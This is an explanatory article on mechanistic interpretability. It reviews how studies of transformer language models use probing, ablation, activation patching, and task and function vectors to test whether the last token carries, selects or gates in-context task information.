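# Does the last token act as a gatekeeper in transformer language models?

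## What would make the last token a gatekeeper?

A language model continues text by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold a separate vector of numbers for each input token. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone, so any information it uses from earlier tokens must first reach that vector.

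The last token is a gatekeeper if computation there determines which task-relevant information the model promotes and which it suppresses. On the rival view, the last token collects an answer worked out at earlier positions, because the model's output comes from the last position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, have found components at the last token that retrieve answers, components that suppress them, and signals that seem to trigger the retrieval.

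### From tokens to a prediction

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors (Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36). Each layer adds something to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

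where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Its input $h'_\ell$ is the state with the attention output already added. (The formula omits a rescaling step.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers communicate by writing to it and reading from it, and the stream does no processing itself. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by writing the negative of what they read. A head or neuron that did this at the last token would be a gatekeeper in the plainest sense.

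Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position $t$ a head adds

$$a_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_V h_i, \qquad A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

with $q_t = W_Q h_t$ and $k_i = W_K h_i$. The four $W$ matrices are the head's learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. Position $t$ supplies a query, every position up to $t$ supplies a key, and their dot product measures how well they match. The fraction on the right, a softmax, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. The head then copies over a mixture of the values, $W_V h_i$, in those proportions. Query and keys settle where a head copies from; the value and output matrices settle what it copies. For a head at the last token, the query comes from the last token's own state, while nearly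 all the keys and values come from states that earlier positions built.

The sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the model adds minus infinity to the match score of every later position, making that position's weight zero. When a model generates text, later tokens do not exist yet, and the mask imposes the same limit in training. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so software can store and reuse them. The mask also constrains any theory of where an answer comes from, since a token's state cannot depend on anything that follows it.

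After the last layer, every position has a final representation that the model could use to predict the following token. To continue the text, the model needs only the prediction at the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers need glasses!* that this prediction usually depends only on the last token's final representation.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In the example few-shot prompt below, the first four lines are demonstrations, each a sentence with its label, and the fifth line is the query.

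```
The bread came out of the oven golden -> foo
a dull film with no plot -> bar
the funniest play in years -> bar
The onions fried slowly in butter -> foo
The rice simmered under a lid ->
```

The last token is the final arrow. The labels are arbitrary, so the model cannot have learned in training that *foo* goes with cooking. If it answers *foo*, it has learned the link from the prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts of this form in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

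Heads at the first *foo* can copy in information about the bread but not the rice, which comes later. All four labels come before the query, so their states would be the same if the prompt ended with a line about a film. The words of the query line can draw on all four demonstrations. The final arrow can also draw on the whole query sentence, though it starts from the same vector as the earlier arrows.

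Gao and Gao traced a single prompt with twelve demonstrations through Qwen3-4B. For each layer, they recorded what the three heads with the largest output at the final arrow attended to. These heads attended to the query sentence in the early layers and to the demonstrations' arrows in layers 10 to 19. In layers 20 to 29, they attended to the labels that matched the query's class, and in later layers to those labels and the first position in the prompt. From layer 20 on, the final arrow also received more output from heads than any other position. Attention patterns do not establish cause, so a trace like this is mainly useful for choosing where to intervene.

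Heads that copy labels are related to the well-known induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences, where it raises the score of [B] after [A][B] … [A]. A head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity into the next position, which lets the induction head find the token that followed the earlier [A]. The paper gives causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but its evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

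The attention to the first position is explained by softmax. Softmax weights add up to one and, as Lee points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), none of them can be exactly zero, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its attention somewhere. The position that receives this spare attention, usually the first, is called the attention sink.

### Probing, ablation and patching

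A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the query is about cooking, from the state at one position and layer. High accuracy shows that the state contains the information, but the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, yet changing those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

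Language models show at least half of this pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a probe and the model's output relied on changed the output much more often than removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may really be detecting the identity of the word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the residual stream contains a good deal of information that never shows up in the next-token prediction, so probing the last token calls for particular care.

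In ablation, the experimenter overwrites a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and looks at what breaks. The choice of filler affects the result. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads they had identified as important, along with some late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. When they used averages over ordinary text, the 67 heads did no better than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all, because this filler pushed the last token's state away from anything the late layers normally receive. The test could distinguish good sets from random ones when they used averages over matching prompts instead.

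Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work. In one measurement the paper cites, this compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

Activation patching swaps one activation for another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". In the cooking prompt, one could replace the rice with a film, save the last token's state at layer 20, insert it into the original run and check whether *bar* becomes more likely than *foo*. A common measure is the margin,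 which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the right answer is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

Patching an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If an output needs both of two heads, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the output. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the output back, and corrupting one does no harm.

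Patching has its own limitations. It detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any machinery that treats rice and films alike. It also overwrites everything else the old state held. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that results can also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and which metric they use. Heimersheim and Nanda's most important warning for the last token is that a late activation already contains the results of everything before it. If patching the last token at layer 30 produces the other answer, then the answer had arrived by layer 30, but the patch doesn't show where the model worked it out.

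### Carrying, selecting, switching

The gatekeeper account bundles together claims that need separate tests.

The weakest claim is that the last token *carries* the task information. By some middle layer, its state should hold enough of the rule (cooking is *foo*, entertainment is *bar*) that the model can perform the task when a researcher copies that state into a prompt without demonstrations. Work on task vectors reports transfers of this kind. The claim would be wrong if no such transfer worked at any layer and researchers could only ever move a finished answer, *foo* or *bar*.

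It is a stronger claim that the last token *selects* the answer. This means that both labels are available at earlier positions, and the computation at the final arrow determines which one goes forward. If so, changing only the last token's queries, while keeping every earlier state the same, should change the answer. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran this type of test in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They saved one head's query at the last token of a prompt that asked for the fruit in a list, and inserted it into a run that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit. It would count against selection if the winning item were already marked before the last token had any effect, and moving that mark changed the answer while changing the last token's query did not. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found such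 marks, mostly when the question came before the list, and the same doubt applies to multiple-choice questions.

The strongest claim is that something in the last token's state switches information on or off, or sets how much gets through. If so, adding or removing a signal at the final arrow should turn the lookup on or off, even when the demonstrations and their stored labels are unchanged. Gao and Gao report such a signal. There should also be components that suppress an answer, so that removing them strengthens it. The claim fails if a random vector of the same size works as well as the supposed signal, or if the information was blocked at an earlier position and never reached the last token.

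Published descriptions do not always distinguish between these. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several right answers, which the model gives one after another, and concludes that the last token aggregates information about recall and suppression in the final layers. A token that only collects information could do that too. Showing that the last token acts as a switch would require evidence that its own state controls the suppression.

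### Is any of this more than architecture?

One might object that the carrying claim is true of every transformer, because everything that affects the output has to pass through the last position. Finding task information there is therefore unsurprising. Patching is especially prone to succeeding for this trivial reason. If an experimenter replaces the last token's state after the final layer with the state from another prompt, the model gives the other prompt's answer, because the output depends on that state alone.

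Gao and Gao ran into a subtler version. They exchanged *foo* and *bar* throughout a prompt, then patched the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, from the exchanged run into the original one. In Qwen3-4B the margin moved by 7.18 nats, exactly the full effect of the exchange. They then proved that this patch must always reproduce the full effect. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so all other positions start out in the same state in both runs. If those positions match the exchanged run when they enter a layer, their queries match too, as do all the keys and values they read, which come either from matching positions or from the patch. They therefore still match when they leave the layer. By the last layer the final arrow holds the exchanged run's state and gives its answer. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even for a transformer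 with random weights. Patching a limited band of layers was more informative. In SmolLM3-3B, layers 21 to 29 at the label tokens accounted for 2.94 of the 5.55 nats.

*Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, puts the objection in terms of information theory. It proves a theorem that the last position's state contains the most information about the input of any position. But the proof assumes that, from one position to the next, the information lost grows by no more than the amount the new token adds, which is almost the conclusion itself in rearranged form.

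Even if the theorem holds and the last token has the most information, it need not have all of it. Barbero and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeating a sequence's last token once changes the last-token state less and less as the sequence gets longer, until the two states are indistinguishable in low-precision arithmetic. When they gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. The architecture guarantees only that whatever affects the answer passes through the last token. The claim that the last token carries the information becomes worth testing once it specifies whether the information arrives as a rule or as a finished answer, and at which layer.

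The architecture does not, however, require the last token to select or switch. The causal mask prevents the labels from comparing the query with the demonstrations, because they come before the query, but the query's own words can make that comparison. Heads at *lid* could match the rice sentence against all four demonstrations and write *foo* into the state there, and a head at the arrow that always attends to the previous word could copy the result. The last token would then carry the answer without selecting anything. How much computation the other positions do is an empirical question, and *All for One* (2025) examines whether computation at the last token is enough for mental arithmetic. Transformers can also retrieve labels without a switch. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, and under two of three training regimes the models learned the task without developing a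 gate.

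## How much of the task does the last token carry?

In October 2023, two research groups independently reported that inserting a vector from a run with demonstrations could make a language model perform the task without them. One group copied the last token's whole state, and the other added up the outputs of a few attention heads. Both results support the claim that the last token carries the task. Later studies tested what these vectors contain, which rules they fail to encode, and how many models they work in.

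### Copying the last token's state

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) examines whether a model condenses its demonstrations into a rule and then applies the rule to the query. The prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", so the last token was an arrow. If the model works in these two stages, the arrow's state after some middle layer should contain the rule, and the later layers should need only that state and the query.

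An ordinary run can't show this. In the early layers the arrow can read the query, so its state may already contain "yellow". In the later layers it can still read the demonstrations, so it may not need a stored rule at all. The procedure removes both possibilities:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the arrow's state after layer L.
2. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
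3. After layer L of this second run, replace the arrow's state with the saved one and let the model finish.

The saved state is called a task vector. The first run contained no corn, so we have no reason to expect the state at its final arrow to hold the answer for corn. If the second run now gives "Yellow", the task vector transferred something more like a rule than an answer.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms, capitals and letter sequences, in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They used separate examples to pick L for each model, and the best L was always an intermediate layer. The models kept about 80–90% of their full-prompt accuracy, compared with 10–20% when given only the query.

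Results varied a good deal around the average. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for the past tense worked as well as the demonstrations (100% against 98%). In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for English to Spanish reached only 26%, compared with 76% for the demonstrations. A few tasks hardly needed a vector. LLaMA 7B named the first letter of a list 87% of the time when it saw only the list and an arrow.

A further test kept the demonstrations in place but inserted a vector for a different task. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense, the model normally got 96% right. With a vector for the gerund inserted, it gave the correct gerund 95% of the time. The model followed an uppercase vector over demonstrations of "next letter" in 77% of cases, and a "first in the list" vector over demonstrations of "last in the list" in 78%. The list result is the weakest evidence of the three, because naming the first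 item is close to what a model like LLaMA 7B does anyway, so merely erasing the prompt's task might have had the same effect. Erasure does not explain the uppercase and gerund results, because LLaMA 7B never produced uppercase letters or gerunds without demonstrations.

In all three cases, the later layers could still attend to the original demonstrations, but the model mostly did not follow them. So the last token's state not only holds a copy of the task but also affects what the later layers do.

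Hendel and colleagues also looked for hints of what the vectors contain by passing them through the step that normally turns a final state into scores for the next token. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top-scoring tokens included "English" and "translate", which had not appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same method returned mostly letters and common short words, even though task vectors worked in that model too. A vector can evidently contain a task in a form that this method does not reveal.

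### Building the vector from a few heads

The other group began with a cruder version of the same idea. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the last token's state over many prompts for one task and added the average to the last token of a prompt without demonstrations. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding the average for antonyms at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the heads that were responsible:

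1. For every head, average its output at the last token over correct prompts for a task.
2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, so that they no longer show any consistent rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this over tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
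5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads.

The sum is the function vector, and ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to produce it. These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the labels in the demonstrations. The experimenter adds the function vector to the last token's state, usually about a third of the way through the model, whereas a task vector replaces that state.

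Over six main tasks, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. On prompts with shuffled labels, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% for GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% for Llama 2 70B. These percentages count only queries that the model could already answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% without demonstrations.

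The averaged states did far worse in the same comparison, at 9.5% without demonstrations. Results of this kind depend heavily on how the experimenter inserts the vector. Hendel and colleagues, who also tested GPT-J, reported 80–90%, but they tuned the layer for each model and overwrote the old state, whereas Todd and colleagues added to it.

A function vector also works in text that looks nothing like a list of demonstrations. After the opening *The word "x", means*, GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added at a late layer. The vector therefore probably triggers computation in the layers that follow. If it only raised the scores of suitable words, adding it at a late layer should work as well as adding it anywhere else.

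Another experiment supports this. Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that favoured the same 100 output words as the real ones. When they used these instead of the real vectors, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. Favouring likely answers, such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, therefore accounts for much of the accuracy on capitals.

Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. One such combination adds the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first item", then subtracts the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when given ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from ten demonstrations.

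### Function-vector heads and induction heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads had been the leading explanation of in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues had studied them mainly in small models. Both kinds of head attend to the labels in demonstrations, so it was unclear whether they were different.

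They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how strongly a head shows the induction attention pattern on a repeated random sequence. The function-vector score is the rise in the right answer's probability measured in step 3 above. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The two scores were still related, since the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

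Ablating the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did not account for this overlap, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss in accuracy. The gap between these two effects grew with model size and was almost absent in the 70-million-parameter model.

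The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads over induction heads, because only the function-vector score measures an effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring the damage on 19 others.

Earlier work by Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion, partly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Getting better at predicting a long text as it goes on and learning a task from ten examples seem to be largely separate abilities.

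The two types of head are also related through training. In saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. This would not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

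### The set of labels, the choice between them, and the wording

Doing a classification task involves knowing which labels are allowed and which one fits the input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these two abilities task recognition and task learning, and in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* they looked for separate attention heads behind each.

Their scores use the model's unembedding vectors. Every token in the vocabulary has one, and its dot product with the final state gives the token's logit. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of label $y$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space that all the label vectors span. For a head that adds $a$ to the last token, the scores are

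$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the right label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. A head has a high recognition score if it pushes the state strongly towards the labels as a group. It has a high learning score if its push within that group favours the right label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, recognition heads attended more to the labels of the demonstrations, and learning heads more to the query.

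Yang and colleagues then ablated the top 3% of each kind of head and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of allowed labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with one of the labels but was worse at choosing the right one.

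Adding the output vectors of recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations brought accuracy back to few-shot levels, while adding those of learning heads helped less. This makes the successes of vector injection less impressive, because a model that has read millions of film reviews can already tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones and may only need a push towards the words "positive" and "negative". The vectors from learning heads worked better for writing reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels.

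Yang and colleagues also found that removing recognition heads had little effect when they replaced the ordinary labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1". They take this as evidence that the two abilities are independent. It could equally mean that the heads they found promote particular familiar words rather than recognise whatever labels a prompt uses.

Their results on induction heads are probably compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, though they seem to contradict them. Removing the top induction heads cut accuracy heavily, mainly because the model stopped answering with allowed labels. But they found that many induction heads also rank high for recognition, and they did not spare heads that had both roles. Yin and Steinhardt had also seen substantial damage before they separated the overlapping heads.

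The last token's state can also encode an answer before it encodes the word for that answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) showed this by copying the last token's state, one layer at a time, from a source prompt into a target prompt with different labels. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The source prompt uses the labels *true* and *false*, and its answer is *true*. The target prompt has a different pair of sentences and uses *cat* for true and *dog* for false, and its answer is *dog*.

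In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, copying the state at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as *dog*. Copying it at layers 18 to 20 made the model answer *cat*, the source run's verdict in the target run's vocabulary, at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. From layer 21 on, the answer gradually shifted to *true*, so by then the state contained the source's actual word. The same order appeared in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and with sentiment and news topics. With four news topics the stages were less distinct, and the models sometimes answered with related words such as "politics".

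Tao and colleagues also tested whether the copied state contained the answer itself or only a summary of the two sentences, from which the target run could work out the answer. They gave the source prompt a different task, such as telling government files from fiction, and kept the original task in the target prompt. In all but one setting, the model still tended to give the source's answer, starting at about the same layers as in the main experiment. The effect varied more, however, and the models needed written instructions to learn the substitute tasks.

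So the last token can carry a rule, a verdict or a word at different depths, though no experiment here tracks all three in one model. Finding the verdict at layer 18 also doesn't show whether the last token computed it or received it from the words of the query.

### Rules that one vector cannot hold

Replacing ten demonstrations with a single vector may lose some information. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like one demonstration made by blending the real ones in fixed proportions.

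Their argument starts from a simplified transformer without softmax, which has to learn a linear rule $y = Wx$ from examples. Earlier theoretical work showed that the best single layer of this kind estimates the rule, up to a constant, as

$$\widehat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each demonstration contributes one term, and several terms together can describe a complicated rule. A task vector replaces the demonstrations with a single pair of weighted sums, $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so the estimate becomes $\bar y\,\bar x^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of $\bar y$.

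Such a matrix cannot swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ unless they are equal or exact opposites. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Both are then multiples of $\bar y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Since the matrix turns $x$ into $y$, it turns $cx$ into $cy$. Therefore $x = cy = c^2x$, and $c$ is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this in a real model, Llama-7B, using ten demonstrations that mixed a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C". The table gives accuracies in per cent.

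| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present to gerund | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to Italian | 84 | 78 | 70 | 47 |
| Present to past | 98 | 91 | 52 | 33 |

Letter case is the clearest example, because the demonstrations work perfectly and the vector does little better than chance. The vector still produces the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. In the last row, the demonstrations also do badly, so the vector's failure is less informative. Antonyms and plain copying survived, with 73% and 98%. The theory allows both because they resemble the two possible swaps.

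The experiment establishes that a task vector loses the two-way rule, as the theory predicts, but the theory may not be the reason. Taken literally, a rank-one rule could not turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals either, yet task vectors do that well, so the real model must be using knowledge from training that the simplified one lacks. A vector that amounted to "make it uppercase" would produce the same errors on the mixed task, and the dummy query could determine which way it changes case.

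A task vector can improve a model's performance more than a single demonstration does. Llama-13B scored 85% on linguistic tasks when given a vector made from ten demonstrations and no demonstrations in the prompt, compared with 56% when given one real demonstration. On translation the figures were 74% and 58%, and on factual knowledge they were about equal.

Since one vector may be too little, Dong and colleagues also tried inserting a different task vector at every arrow in prompts with a few demonstrations. On the two-way tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow, and 72.5% with one at each arrow. Averaged over all types of task, the extra vectors added about one percentage point. This is some evidence that the earlier arrows also carry useful task information, but the gain is too small to show that they carry information that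 the last one lacks.

### How far the result generalises

The original studies each covered a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages. For each model-task pair, it compared accuracy with an inserted vector to accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows the share of pairs that reached a given fraction of the five-demonstration accuracy with the inserted vector.

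| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because each uses the best layer for that model and task, and the "best settings" row also uses the best number of heads and the best strength. Even so, task vectors recovered 90% of the few-shot accuracy in only about a third of cases. All seven models with 13 billion parameters or more did reasonably well with task vectors. Translation out of English did badly in many models. Compared with their base versions, models with further training after pretraining did better with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and found none.

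The task may also be spread across more than a few heads. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The function vector in GPT-J used only ten heads.

The last token may carry information about the task even in models where injection fails. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests, function vectors failed to restore accuracy in Pythia 2.8B, but task vectors had worked in that model for most of Hendel and colleagues' tasks. A model may also build up the task over several layers, or draw on the demonstrations again late in the forward pass, so that no single layer holds everything. So although a successful transfer is good evidence that the state contains the task, a failed one shows only that the particular vector was not enough at that layer.

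### When the prompt gives an instruction

Many prompts state the task without demonstrations. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by a query. They used versions of OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters and looked at the last token of the instruction, the full stop. The causal mask prevents this token's state from depending on the query.

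They saved this state, ran the model on the query with a single filler token in place of the instruction, and overwrote the filler's state with the saved one. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The task was therefore available before the query began, at a position other than the last token of the prompt. Attention still had to carry it to later positions for it to affect the answer.

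Patching one layer often did little, but patching two together could do more than the sum of their separate effects, as with layers 3 and 7 when the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues confirmed this with a statistical test, but they ran it on the ten best pairs of layers for each task, which favours such a result. If the effect is general, it would help explain why vectors inserted at a single layer so often fail.

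They also traced the strongest attention paths from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. The paths for different instructions ran through nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but through different heads later. The researchers conclude that the stored instruction selects which circuit handles the query. The tracing involved no intervention, so this part of the evidence is correlational. The animal task's instruction had two sentences, and the full stop after the first had more strong paths to the answer than the full stop after the second. The model seems to store an instruction as soon as it is complete enough to use.

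### Is the carrying claim right?

The claim passes the previous section's test. Using a dummy query, researchers transferred a vector that worked on new inputs, and they did this at middle layers, well before the model's output word was determined. For one-word tasks such as verb forms, capitals and translation into English, the last token can carry most of what the demonstrations provide. In other models and tasks, a single vector recovers half of that or less, and for two-way rules it can lose the part that matters.

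The model had already learned most of these tasks in training, so the vector only had to identify the right one. For the prompt in which cooking is *foo* and entertainment is *bar*, the vector would have to carry more information, because the labels are arbitrary. The injection experiments offer little evidence that a single vector can hold a new link between topic and label. If it can't, the last token has to attend to the demonstrations to get the label.

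## How does the last token look up answers stored at earlier tokens?

In the most closely examined models, each label token stores the class of the sentence before it. Attention heads at the last token then compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. Most of the evidence comes from Gao and Gao, who studied two-class prompts in small models.

### Which earlier tokens matter?

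Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, measured which parts of a few-shot prompt a model relies on. Their prompts had four demonstrations of the form "Article: … Answer: Sports", followed by a test example. They sorted the demonstrations' tokens into template tokens ("Article:", "Answer:" and line breaks), stopwords (mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and content words (the rest of the article). The model processed the whole prompt, but the test example could attend only to some of these types, and always to the labels and the opening instruction. The table gives Llama 33B's accuracy, averaged over six classification datasets.

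| Visible to the test example, besides the labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 81.6 |
| Template and stopwords | 80.1 |
| Template only | 79.2 |
| Template and content words | 77.3 |
| Stopwords only | 72.3 |
| Stopwords and content words | 48.9 |
| Content words only | 47.9 |
| No demonstrations at all | 54.6 |

Bai and colleagues found that hiding the content words from the test example lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while deleting them from the prompt lowered it to 70.4%. Other tokens must therefore have absorbed information from the content words before the test example attended to those tokens.

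Accuracy fell to 48.9% without the template tokens, but much of that drop came from leaving the content words visible rather than from losing the template, since accuracy was 72.3% with stopwords alone. The experiment can't show how much the labels contribute, because they always stayed visible. It also doesn't isolate what the last token reads, because the mask applied to every token of the test example.

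Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, propose a three-step route for this information:

1. Encode: attention moves information about each sentence into the token just before its label, usually a colon.
2. Merge: the label token copies that information from the colon and combines it with the label's own identity.
3. Retrieve and copy: the last token, which is the query's own colon, attends to labels whose stored sentences resemble the query and copies them.

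One test of this route in Llama 3 8B zeroed the attention links that each step needs. With four demonstrations and no links cut, accuracy was 68.6%. Cutting the links from sentences to colons in the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 30.6 points, and cutting them in the query lowered it by 28.4. Cutting the links from the labels to the last token lowered it by 10.2 points, and cutting those from the colons to the labels lowered it by 3.4. Random cuts of the same size lowered it by less than 2 points.

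Removing the demonstrations lowered performance by 17.9 points, so they must also help in some way other than through the link from the labels to the last token. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model computes an answer for each line at that line's colon and can use it at later colons. But cutting all the links between colons lowered performance by only 1.6 points.

The 3.4-point loss is surprisingly small, given that the third step is supposed to depend on the second. One reason may be that the labels were ordinary words such as "positive", which a model can match to a review without any demonstrations. The label token may also get information directly from its sentence rather than through the colon. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found that this direct link was largely sufficient in Gemma-2 2B, although their prompts used a different separator.

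Bakalova and colleagues also ran the reverse of this ablation. They kept only the links from each demonstration's input to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the last token. In every other link, they replaced the activations with ones from prompts made of random words. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on copying, past tenses and matching athletes to sports, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. When the prompt had ten demonstrations, restoring some of the links between them brought accuracy back to at least 90% of normal on every task.

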